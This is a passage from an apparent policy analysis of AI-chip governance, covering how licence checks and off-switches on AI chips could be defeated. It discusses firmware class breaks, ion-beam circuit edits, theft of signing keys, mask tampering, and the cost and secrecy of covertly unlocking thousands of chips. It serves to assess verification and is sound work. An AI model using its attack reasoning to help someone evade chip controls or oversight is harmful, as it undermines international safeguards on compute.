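One side has a chip design to promote and the other has enclosures, and neither reports an experiment on an AI chip. If finer beams are available, the resolution of common tools is a poor reason for confidence in the chip's protection. The number of edits required is a better reason, because each edit adds work and another chance of ruining the chip. But that protection exists only in Petrie's proposal. A simpler design, with one licence check in one place, might take only a few edits to defeat.

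### The track record, and how little testing lies behind it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reviews the general track record of hardware security, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts. It describes the record as "mixed at best" and concludes that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of products from leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had secure boot failures.

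Several experts recommended moving security functions into a dedicated region of the chip, since a simpler circuit is easier to secure. Nvidia's AI chips instead rely on a processor that also handles other tasks. One expert added that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Dedicated hardware should make an attack more expensive, but that record gives no reason to expect it to prevent one.

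Part of the problem is commercial. Another expert told the RAND team that it is very difficult to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security. The flaw behind TEE.fail, for example, came from a design that could encrypt far more memory. Hardware flaws are also usually permanent. Baker and colleagues note that removing one might mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

Academics in the interviews said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. At the time of the RAND paper, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that have one rarely pay more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. At December's quotes, the black-market premium on a single B300 was about three times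 that amount. Someone who discovered how to unlock these chips would earn much more by selling the method than by reporting it.

With so little outside testing, the number of known flaws is a poor measure of quality. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. That could mean AMD's firmware is worse, or that more people looked for flaws in it. Nvidia's chips are particularly hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how the H100 generation's protection works from scattered sources, because Nvidia publishes no full specification. Such secrecy slows attackers too, but it is least effective against states, which can recruit or bribe insiders and steal documents.

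Outside researchers found serious flaws in Nvidia products in 2026, though not by physical attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes software that causes errors in a graphics card's memory by accessing it in particular patterns. The researchers used these errors to take over a machine, even though the card had the error correction Nvidia recommended as a defence. They confirmed the attack on four workstation cards, but found no such errors in the type of memory that data-centre chips like the H100 use. In related work, University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that an attacker who shares a machine with a victim can steal the victim's encryption keys while they are in the graphics card's memory.

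Neither result gives an owner the chip's attestation key or removes a restriction on the chip. In both cases the attacker is a user who wants more control over a shared machine, and an owner already has that control. The results do show that a defence Nvidia recommended failed when outsiders tested it.

### Phones got better

The iPhone, which also restricts what its owner can do, is the best example of improvement. In the early to mid-2010s, users commonly "jailbroke" their phones to run software that Apple had not approved. Baker and colleagues quote the CNAS report's finding that publicly known methods now work only on phones with operating systems several years out of date. Apple achieved this on a complex, mass-produced chip, even though millions of owners had a motive to break it.

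The comparison has limits. The finding covers only public methods, and someone with a valuable private method has good reason to keep it secret. Jailbreaks are mostly software attacks, which Apple can often stop with an update, whereas an AI chip's owner may attack the silicon itself. Apple has also had well over a decade of attacks to learn from, and AI chips have had nothing comparable. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years to close the gap therefore looks optimistic, at least for protection against physical attack.

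### The price nobody has published

There appears to be no public figure for the cost of altering a current AI chip so that it escapes a restriction and keeps working. This is the most important figure for operating licences. The cases above don't provide it, because TEE.fail did not tamper with the AI chip, IOActive destroyed its samples, and the successful disturbances were on a microcontroller.

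One reason for the gap is that today's AI chips have no licence check to remove. Any estimate therefore depends on a design that does not yet exist. The cost could be as low as that of a home-made laser or as high as that of thousands of edits with the finest ion beams available, so comparing an estimate with the $31,000 per chip that a secret project could afford would be guesswork. Practice chips alone could make the first successful attack expensive. IOActive expects a real attacker to obtain several samples of the target, and five B300s would cost about $345,000 at American prices.

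A manufacturer could narrow the range by building a prototype with a licence check and paying outsiders to attack it. Raspberry Pi's four prizes totalled $80,000, a little more than one B300 costs in the United States.

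## When does breaking one chip defeat many?

A class break is an attack that, once developed, defeats many chips at little extra cost. For example, if someone finds a firmware flaw that lets them switch off the licence check, the same software will unlock every chip of that model.

If a defeated chip is worth *v* to the attacker, an attack with fixed cost *F* and cost per chip *c* pays off once the number of chips exceeds

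*F* / (*v* − *c*).

Suppose that unlocking a B300 restores its full American price of about $69,000, and that the attack costs $10 million to develop. If unlocking each chip then costs nothing, the attacker breaks even at 145 chips. If each chip requires $60,000 of laboratory work, the attacker needs more than 1,100 chips to break even. If the work costs more than $69,000 per chip, the attacker loses money however many chips are unlocked.

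### One secret per chip

Designers try to reach that last case by ensuring that no single chip yields more than it costs to break. Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas stated this principle in *Intel SGX Explained* (2016), an analysis of SGX, an early Intel trusted execution environment. They thought that a processor's architecture could not stop someone who opens the package and works on the circuits, so the remaining defence was to limit what an attacker could gain from each chip. *TEE Chip Attacks*, an essay for designers of blockchain systems, quotes the passage and concludes that chips are secure "through economic incentives, not through physics". Its author guesses that an attack on one processor might cost about $1 million, but knows of no reported attack with a stated cost.

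The main way to limit what an attacker gains from breaking one chip is to give every chip its own secrets. Intel's early SGX patents, as the essay recounts, show how a shared secret can undermine this. They describe keys stored in fuses large enough to read under a good microscope, and encrypted with a second key built into the processor's circuitry. The second key is harder to find, but it is the same in every chip made from one mask, the stencil that sets the circuit pattern. An attacker could sacrifice one processor to recover it, and would then only need to read the fuses of each other chip made from that mask. Later patents add a secret derived from tiny random differences between chips, though the processors Intel sold may not match either description.

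Even when every chip has its own attestation key, the verifier's checks determine how much a thief can do with one copied key. A location check addresses a particular chip, so hiding the removal of a thousand chips takes a thousand keys. But if the verifier only checks that some genuine chip signed the answer, one key can sign for any number of machines, as in the TEE.fail attack. A verifier can prevent this by keeping a register of chips and rejecting any identity that appears in two places.

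A verifier can also revoke a stolen key by no longer accepting it, but only if it knows about the theft, which a covert attacker will try to hide. The manufacturer's signing key, which certifies that each chip's key is genuine, is much more valuable to an attacker. Whoever stole it could certify keys for any number of nonexistent chips without opening a real one, and revoking it would cast doubt on every genuine chip it had certified.

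For operating licences, giving each chip its own secret is not enough to satisfy the principle. Even if breaking one B300 doesn't help an attacker break the next, the attacker still gets a working B300, for which Chinese dealers were asking up to $375,000 in December. The principle also assumes that the attacker is after money, and a state seeking a military advantage may not be.

### Fixing chips that are already in use

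A manufacturer can sometimes repair a class break with new firmware. *SGX.fail*, by Seto, Yurek and colleagues, describes how Intel did this repeatedly as researchers found new hardware attacks on SGX. Most SGX users wanted the repair, but under chip governance, an owner who is exploiting a flaw has a strong incentive to refuse the update.

The security module that CNAS proposes would address this by stopping the chip from working unless it has up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. The regulator could then withhold the next licence until the owner installs the fix. This can work for a flaw in the operation counter, for example, but it fails if the flaw disables the licence check, because the chip would then run without a new licence.

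This kind of repair doesn't work for flaws in the circuits themselves. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if an encryption method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

### Thousands of checks on every chip

The CNAS module puts the licence check in one hardened place, so a successful edit there might unlock the whole chip. Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* spreads the check over thousands of blocks, each controlling an essential function. For example, one block might route data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If many blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

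When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to whoever issues licences. The issuer signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero, until the next licence arrives. Petrie chose an allowance that runs down because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building.

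The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, they would receive about 3.65 × 10^13 licences in total. The chance that a new random number matches any of the old ones would be that total divided by 2^128, or roughly 10^-25.

The blocks in the main design also contain no secret, only the issuer's public key, which is part of the circuit pattern. An attacker using the method that IOActive used to read a microcontroller's memory would therefore destroy an expensive chip and recover only that public key.

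The blocks take up little room. A published circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures, a common type of digital signature, needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip.

To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the functions they control intact. With 10,000 blocks, that would take at least 5,000 successful edits. The secret project that could afford $31,000 per chip could spend about $6 on each edit. If each edit took an hour, one machine would need 208 days to finish one chip.

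The edits also have to leave the chip working. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, only 0.7% of chips would survive 5,000 edits. The attacker would use up about 150 B300s, worth some $10 million, for each one that worked. If the chance were one in 10,000, about 61% would survive. The protection depends heavily on how reliable the edits are, and nobody has published a measurement of that reliability on an AI chip.

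The multiplication holds only if the blocks share no weak point. One of Petrie's variants replaces the random number with a counter in permanent memory, and writing to that memory requires a high-voltage supply that several blocks would probably share. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might be able to disable the supply. This single attack could defeat many blocks.

### Is 40,000 transistors enough?

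Ansari thinks the budget "appears tight". Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to hide their computations from someone measuring their power use, and more to detect deliberate disturbances. Judging by how much space this circuitry takes up in those devices, he doubts that it would all fit in such a small block.

Half of Ansari's objection doesn't apply to the main design, because protection against measurement keeps secrets from leaking, and a block that checks a signature with a public key has no secrets to leak. The other half does apply. Someone who disturbs the check at the right moment might get a false licence accepted, and detectors for this take up space. Petrie lists them as a countermeasure but doesn't include them in the estimate of 40,000 transistors per block. Even if the blocks had to be ten times larger, though, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100,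 and 1,000 would take up 0.5%. Ansari's point is a good reason to doubt that strong protection would take up almost no space, but it doesn't show that the design can't work.

Reliability may be a bigger concern for manufacturers. Petrie concedes that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one in a million chance of failing, and one failure spoiled the results, 1% of chips would be faulty.

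Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and there appears to be no published test of Petrie's design. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, also opposes the idea. It has called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and an invitation to disaster.

### The same mistake ten thousand times

Thousands of blocks make more work for an attacker who has to alter each one, but they don't protect against a flaw they all share, such as a design error. If the random number generator sometimes repeated a number, the owner of any chip of that model could save old licences and reuse them when their numbers came up again, without opening the chip. If some useful calculation could run entirely on circuits that no block controls, a programmer could write software that avoids the blocks, and others could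 copy it.

For the second problem, Petrie suggests auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks control every path. He also suggests putting several different block designs on each chip, so that one error doesn't affect all the blocks. This protects better than his other suggestion of varying the physical layout of a single design, which would slow down someone with an ion beam but leave the same logical error in every layout.

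Firmware is usually the easier target. It is far more complex than a signature check, and finding a flaw in it may not require physical access, as with the software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, which he considers the fastest to deploy but more exposed to attacks on a single point of failure. The first operating licences for AI chips would probably use firmware too, so for several years a class break through firmware may be a more realistic danger than thousands of ion-beam edits.

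### Stealing the key that signs the licences

Even if an off-switch stores no secrets on the chip, the issuer holds a private key that signs licences, and anyone who copies that key can issue as many licences as they want. If a million chips accepted licences signed by the same key, a copy of it would unlock hardware worth $69 billion at the B300's American price. Nobody would need to alter the chips, so an inspector who took one apart would find nothing wrong with it.

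Under Costan and Devadas's principle, stealing such a key should cost more than $69 billion, which no security system can guarantee. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips. With 10,000 chips per key, the value of a stolen key falls to $690 million. But the public key is part of the circuit pattern, so each batch would presumably need at least one new mask. He also recommends that several independent parties hold keys and sign together, so a thief would have to rob or bribe more than one of them.

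If someone steals the key used to sign licences, there is no good way to fix chips already sold. A website can replace a leaked key the same day, but a chip with a hardwired public key will accept the thief's licences for as long as it runs.

The issuer also has to avoid losing the key. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that depend on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. That would be a class break against the chips' owners, and the possibility gives some substance to Nvidia's objection. To guard against such a loss, Petrie wants encrypted backups in several countries, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

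### Altering the chip before it exists

Someone who can change a chip's design, or the masks at the factory, can weaken every chip in a production run at no cost per chip. Ansari expects this attack from states. It requires an accomplice or an intruder at the chip's designer or manufacturer. It also has to happen before production, so it doesn't help a dealer who already has locked chips.

Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If the whole run was altered, any chip sampled will contain the change, but recognising it is difficult. An extra connection that makes a block accept every licence could be a tiny change among 80 billion transistors. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches the intended design as an open research problem.

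Cheaper inspection can rule out some alterations. bunnie studios, a hardware engineer's blog, describes how infrared images taken through the silicon put an upper limit on the amount of memory in a chip. Even the smallest standard memory blocks are much larger than the finest detail in these images, so an inspector can count them and compare the number with the published design. The method suits open designs because it needs a reference for comparison. The blog also raises the question of whether an attacker could hide just a few bytes, and a change to a licence check might not need any memory.

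Rival states have reason to distrust each other's chips. China might suspect that an American design contains a hidden way to turn the chips off or leak data, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese design contains a hidden way around the licence. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on features inside the chip.

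### Broken cryptography

Every function described so far depends on nobody being able to produce a valid signature without the private key. If a mathematical discovery let an attacker do this for one signature method, they could forge licences for every chip that uses it. They could forge attestations just as easily, so location checks would fail too.

This risk became much less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical, so better programming can't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms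 meant to withstand quantum computers.

Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), describes the current transition as a move from elliptic curves and RSA, another older method, to post-quantum algorithms. Elliptic curves are therefore an obvious candidate for the unnamed weaknesses, but it's unclear from the announcement whether they are affected, or how badly. Even a real weakness might not make forging signatures practical. Still, it would be hard to justify building an elliptic-curve check permanently into a new chip now as its only protection.

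Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets rules for the most sensitive US government networks, called for a faster switch to post-quantum methods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the measure of readiness is now agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another, rather than faith in any single algorithm.

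An off-switch is harder to secure if the issuer can replace its cryptographic algorithm remotely, because an attacker may find a way to replace it too. Petrie builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can change it, by accident or on purpose.

Petrie's alternative is to put different algorithms in different blocks from the start. Suppose a third of 10,000 blocks used an algorithm that someone later broke. The chip would be easier to unlock, but an attacker who had to defeat 5,000 blocks could defeat only about 3,300 with forged licences and would still have to edit the other 1,700.

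Some blocks might use no cryptography. In Petrie's example, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and a monthly licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences the owner may have seen half of the bits. The owner would then know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2^25 combinations at one per second would take about a year.

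That estimate is too optimistic if the owner can get a new random selection for every guess, perhaps by restarting the chip. The owner then knows each requested bit with probability one half, and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, about one in 1.8 million, so the expected wait is three weeks. A larger secret or a longer delay between guesses would fix this. These blocks do store secrets, but reading the secrets out of the silicon would destroy the only chip on which they are useful.

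### How AI changes the price of a flaw

Finding a flaw in firmware, circuit logic or mathematics is mostly skilled analysis, which AI now does well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method being considered as a post-quantum standard. The model also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the work on HAWK took about 60 hours, and neither result affects systems in use. Anthropic put the usage cost of the HAWK attack at about $100,000, less than the American price of two B300s.

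This is the cost of one success against a fairly new method. Elliptic curves, by contrast, have had decades of scrutiny, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said what their December discoveries cost. But it is fairly clear that attacks are getting cheaper. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

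Lowering the fixed cost of a class break may not change much for a large, well-funded attacker. A break that costs $10 million already pays for itself after 145 chips, so someone who wants 10,000 would pay for it anyway. At $100,000, it pays for itself after two chips. The lower cost therefore mainly affects smaller attackers, such as a reseller with a few servers, and the total number of flaws people find.

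AI helps much less with attacks that need separate physical work on every chip. It might reduce the fixed cost by helping an attacker interpret images of a circuit and plan the edits, but the 5,000 edits would still take machine time and could still ruin the chip. As analysis gets cheaper, Petrie's blocks remain just as effective against ion beams, but more of the remaining risk comes from the errors, keys and algorithms that the blocks share.

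AI companies are trying to keep these abilities away from attackers. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and at first limited its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Such limits may stop a reseller, but they are less likely to stop a state with its own AI laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

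Defenders can use the same tools before a chip goes into production. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help engineers identify what needs protection, plan security tests and prepare formal proofs that a circuit behaves as intended. Its case study covers one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator, which is much smaller than a complete data-centre chip. A signature check of 40,000 transistors is small enough that its designers could plausibly examine it exhaustively.

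Green argues that this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can discard the weak ones. HAWK, for example, failed before anyone depended on it. Designers can also discard a weak off-switch, but only until production begins. They can test the circuit only with the AI models available by then, while an owner can keep attacking it with each new model for as long as the chip is worth unlocking.

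## What does it cost to defeat thousands of chips in secret?

If nobody finds a class break, an attacker has to work on the chips one by one. A covert attacker must also keep the work hidden, from the first equipment order until the altered chips are back in their servers. The attack pays when

*n*[(1 − *y*)*b* − *yV* − *m*] > *F* + *P*(*n*)*L*.

The attacker works on *n* chips and ruins a share *y* of them. Each surviving chip is worth *b* more to the attacker free than under the rules. Each ruined chip costs the attacker its price, *V*. The work costs *m* per chip, whether or not the chip survives. The bracket is therefore the average profit per chip attacked, and *m* + *yV* is the cost per chip, called *c* in the simpler formula *F* + *nc*. The right side contains the fixed cost *F* of developing the attack and the expected loss from discovery, which is the chance *P*(*n*) that someone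 discovers an attack on *n* chips multiplied by the damage *L* that follows.

Suppose freeing a $30,000 chip earns $20,000, the work costs $5,000, and one chip in ten is destroyed. The average profit is then $18,000 − $3,000 − $5,000 = $10,000 per chip. The profit on a thousand chips is $10 million, which has to cover both *F* and the risk of discovery.

Like the earlier condition *pL* > *G*, the formula assumes the attacker keeps the gain after discovery. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) counts the gain only if the evader escapes. Applying that assumption here would mean multiplying *b* by 1 − *P*(*n*). The strategic value of a frontier model would be in addition to *b*.

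### Two attacks on 10,000 chips

Nobody has published the cost of altering an AI chip, so the two examples below are only illustrative. Both use 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100.

In the first case, a cheap attack, the work costs $1,000 per chip and ruins 1% of the chips. The total is $13 million plus *F*, with $10 million for the work and $3 million for 100 dead chips. Chinese workshops charge $1,400 to $2,800 to repair one of these chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). At those prices, the total would be $17 million to $31 million plus *F*. Repair prices show what skilled bench work on these chips costs, but they are not evidence that such work could defeat the chips' protection.

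The second is a laboratory attack, in which the work costs $50,000 per chip and ruins 20% of the chips. The total is $560 million plus *F*, made up of $500 million for the work and $60 million for the 2,000 ruined chips. Each of the 8,000 working chips costs $70,000 to free, compared with about $1,300 in the cheap attack. To end up with 10,000 working chips, the laboratory would have to start with 12,500 and spend $700 million.

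H100s sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. Getting one past a location check would therefore bring in at most $15,000 to $23,000. The cheap attack would be quite profitable at that price, but the laboratory attack would lose money on every chip. Even if an H100 were worthless without a licence, unlocking it for $70,000 would cost more than the unlocked chip would sell for.

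For the B300, by contrast, even the expensive laboratory attack would make money if buyers pay anything close to the prices quoted in China in December. Those quotes imply a premium of $306,000, while the attack would cost about $80,000 per working chip at the B300's American price of $69,000.

### Which input decides the result?

The next table changes one input of the laboratory example at a time.

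| Change | Total for 10,000 chips, before *F* | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | $560 million | $70,000 |
| Work costs $10,000 per chip | $160 million | $20,000 |
| Work costs $150,000 per chip | $1.56 billion | $195,000 |
| 1% of chips die | $503 million | $50,800 |
| 50% of chips die | $650 million | $130,000 |
| Chips cost $69,000 | $638 million | $79,800 |

The cost of the work, *m*, has the largest effect. Cutting it by 80% saves $400 million, while cutting losses from 20% to 1% of chips saves only $57 million. Losses become the largest factor when most of the chips die. If nine in ten did, each working chip would cost $770,000. The fixed cost hardly matters at this scale, since $100 million of development would add only $12,500 to the cost of each working chip. For an expensive attack, then, the main question is whether *b* exceeds *m* by enough to cover the dead chips.

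For a cheap attack, the risk of discovery matters far more than the cost of carrying it out. Suppose each freed H100 brings $15,000 and the attack costs $10 million to develop. The attacker would make about $125 million before any penalty. If discovery would cost the attacker $3 billion, the attack would lose money on average once the chance of discovery exceeded about 4%.

A large enough number of chips can favour the attacker. *P*(*n*) can't exceed 1, so the expected loss stops growing at *L*, but the profit keeps growing with *n*. In the same example, an attacker with more than about 220,000 chips would gain more than it lost even if discovery were certain, as long as it kept the gain. A fixed penalty is therefore a poor deterrent for the largest violations, and a penalty per chip would work better. If the profit per chip is negative, as in the laboratory attack on H100s, attacking more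 chips only loses more money.

### How many machines would it take?

A focused ion beam works on one chip at a time. If each chip needs a week, 10,000 chips would keep about 192 machines busy for a year. A budget of $50,000 per chip would allow $2.6 million a year for each machine, including purchase, operators and upkeep. IOActive put the price of an ordinary machine at several hundred thousand dollars. One precise enough for an AI chip presumably costs more, but the budget might still be enough.

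The number of machines depends on how long each chip takes:

| Machine time per chip | Machines needed to finish 10,000 chips in a year | Cost per chip at $2.6 million per machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 | $300 |
| One day | 28 | $7,100 |
| One week | About 192 | $50,000 |
| 208 days | About 5,700 | $1.5 million |

The 208 days correspond to 5,000 edits of one hour each, which an attacker might need to defeat the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A chip with a single licence check might take only an hour or a day. The chip's design could therefore change the cost of the work by a factor of 5,000, far more than the uncertainty about any other input.

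Commercial laboratories already edit advanced chips. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) describes the company editing features smaller than 10 nanometres with a gallium beam and supplying "hundreds of edited samples" for demonstrations and testing. Thermo Fisher sells a circuit-editing machine for chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. This supports jonathan h's view that ion beams can edit features as small as those of AI chips.

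Both sources are advertisements, however, and neither gives a price or a time per chip. Hundreds of samples are also far fewer than 10,000. EAG's customers are chip designers, who know where to cut and may need the modified chip only for a demonstration. An attacker may have to work out the layout first, and then needs the modified chip to run at full load for months or years.

The evidence of capacity is better for simpler work. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes one company that services up to 500 Nvidia chips a month and tests them in a room with 256 servers. Another handles up to 200 a month, according to BNN Bloomberg. A dozen firms working at rates between these two could service 10,000 chips in about two to four months. If someone found an attack that needed only this kind of work, a lack of workshops would not limit it.

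Attackers also need to defeat fewer chips when each chip is more powerful. By Parshall's figures, eight of Nvidia's B200s, from the generation after the H100, have about the computing power of 18 H100s. An attacker who wanted the power of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 4,400 B200s. If each chip still took a week and $50,000 to defeat, the work would cost $222 million instead of $500 million and occupy 85 machines instead of 192. A defence that adds a fixed cost per chip therefore gets weaker with each generation.

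### Is it economically implausible?

Ansari gives neither a figure nor a source for the claim that attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* doesn't estimate the cost of its thousands of edits either. No published estimate appears to support the claim.

In the laboratory example, the attack costs $560 million plus *F*, which fits within the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes for his secret project. The budget is tighter if the project also has to buy the chips. Buying and altering 10,000 H100s would cost $800 million, leaving $200 million for development, buildings and electricity. The project would get 8,000 working chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year. To get 10,000 working chips, it would have to buy and alter 12,500, which would use up the whole $1 billion.

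Whether this is implausible depends on the attacker. A reseller would not pay $70,000 to free a chip that sells for $50,000, but a state that already owns the chips and expects a military advantage might well pay $560 million. Ansari's claim would hold for nearly every attacker if chips had Petrie's thousands of blocks, since freeing 10,000 chips at $1.5 million each would cost $15 billion. But no such chips exist, and for a simpler design the claim could be wrong by a wide margin.

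A second version of the claim concerns secrecy instead of cost. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting AI hardware in protective enclosures. They argue that tamper-evident enclosures are sufficient for verification because nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre without detection. Like Ansari, they give no numbers.

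Their argument also depends on how many chips each enclosure holds, and Petrie and Aarne consider anything from a single chip to a whole rack. Tampering with 10,000 chips means opening and resealing 10,000 enclosures if each chip has its own, but only 139 if each enclosure holds a rack of 72. Larger enclosures make maintenance and cooling easier, but they lose much of the protection that comes from making an attacker open so many.

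### The people who would know

If each of the 192 machines needs five operators to run day and night, the laboratory attack employs 960 operators. With managers and the data-centre staff who remove and return the chips, about 1,000 people would know something was going on, whereas the cheap attack might need 50 people.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate how long such a group could keep its secret. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

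1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. The estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year.

For 1,000 people over two years, the formula gives a 0.8% chance of exposure at the lowest rate and 35% at the highest. For 50 people, the range is 0.04% to 2.4%. To keep the risk below 5% for five years, a project could employ about 2,500 people at the lowest rate but only 42 at the highest. The model supports the idea that large projects are harder to hide, but a verifier can't use it to judge whether a 1,000-person project would probably stay secret.

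The estimates of *p* have errors in both directions. The data leave out secrets that never came out, which pushes the estimates up. Grimes also counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, which pushes them down. The formula wrongly limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, however many people are involved. Replacing the expression in square brackets with *pN* removes the limit and raises the worst case only from 35% to 39%.

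The FBI case casts doubt on Grimes's further assumption that a single leak exposes everything. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who eventually exposed the problems, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Staff would need a way to reach a verifier directly, and the verifier would have to act quickly, because a large cluster can finish a training run within weeks.

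*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility": a secret is likely to come out if the people keeping it have little to lose and much to gain by betraying it. Baker and colleagues suggest using this in AI agreements by offering whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips help it collect. On a $3 billion penalty, that would be $300 million to $900 million, which is probably more than the laboratory attack's entire wage bill.

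A private project would find it very hard to compete with such a reward. The reward would be less effective against a state that watches its staff and can punish their families. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. They concede that a state might still find enough loyal people and tell each of them very little.

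Developing the attack requires rarer skills than carrying it out. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacks. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more researchers. The leading American groups know each other, so a verifier could perhaps contact most of the experts and might notice if several disappeared into a government programme. But the verifier would not find experts whom a state had trained in secret this way.

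Experience with nuclear weapons also suggests that people are the best source of evidence. The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that human intelligence is the surest way to find a secret store of weapons or nuclear material, and that other methods would probably fail because such a store needs few people and little activity. An attack on 10,000 chips would involve much more activity. Still, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes AI research as harder to detect than past weapons programmes, and suggests sting operations as well as whistleblower channels. A sting might work well against resellers, who would have to find someone to unlock their chips, but less well against a state with its own laboratory.

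### Machines to buy and chips to explain

An order for 192 advanced circuit-editing machines would be hard to miss if the few companies that make them had to report large sales. A country with its own chip industry could avoid such an order by borrowing machines its manufacturers already use to analyse faults. Those manufacturers would have less capacity for their own work, and more people would have to know what the machines were being used for.

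The chips also have to be away from their servers. With 192 in the laboratory at any time, 2% of the 10,000-chip cluster is missing, the equivalent of 24 eight-chip servers. If transport and testing take another two weeks, nearly 6% is missing. The lost income is small. A B300 that rents for $7.19 an hour loses about $1,200 in a week, so a week's absence for each of the 10,000 chips would cost $12 million. Explaining the absences is harder than bearing that loss, particularly if the chips have to respond to daily location checks.

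Ordinary breakdowns provide some cover. Industry sources quoted by BNN Bloomberg say that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year. The 100 chips ruined by the cheap attack would be hard to notice among these. The laboratory attack ruins 2,000, which is about the low end of that range. Unlike the ruined chips, though, most chips that need repair presumably go back into service. A rule requiring owners to hand over dead chips for examination would make such losses much riskier for the attacker and would cost honest owners little.

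The surviving chips must also fit their old cooling equipment, answer the verifier's requests as before, and have packages and any seals that appear untouched. These requirements add to *m* for every chip, but an overt attacker can ignore them.

### Working more slowly

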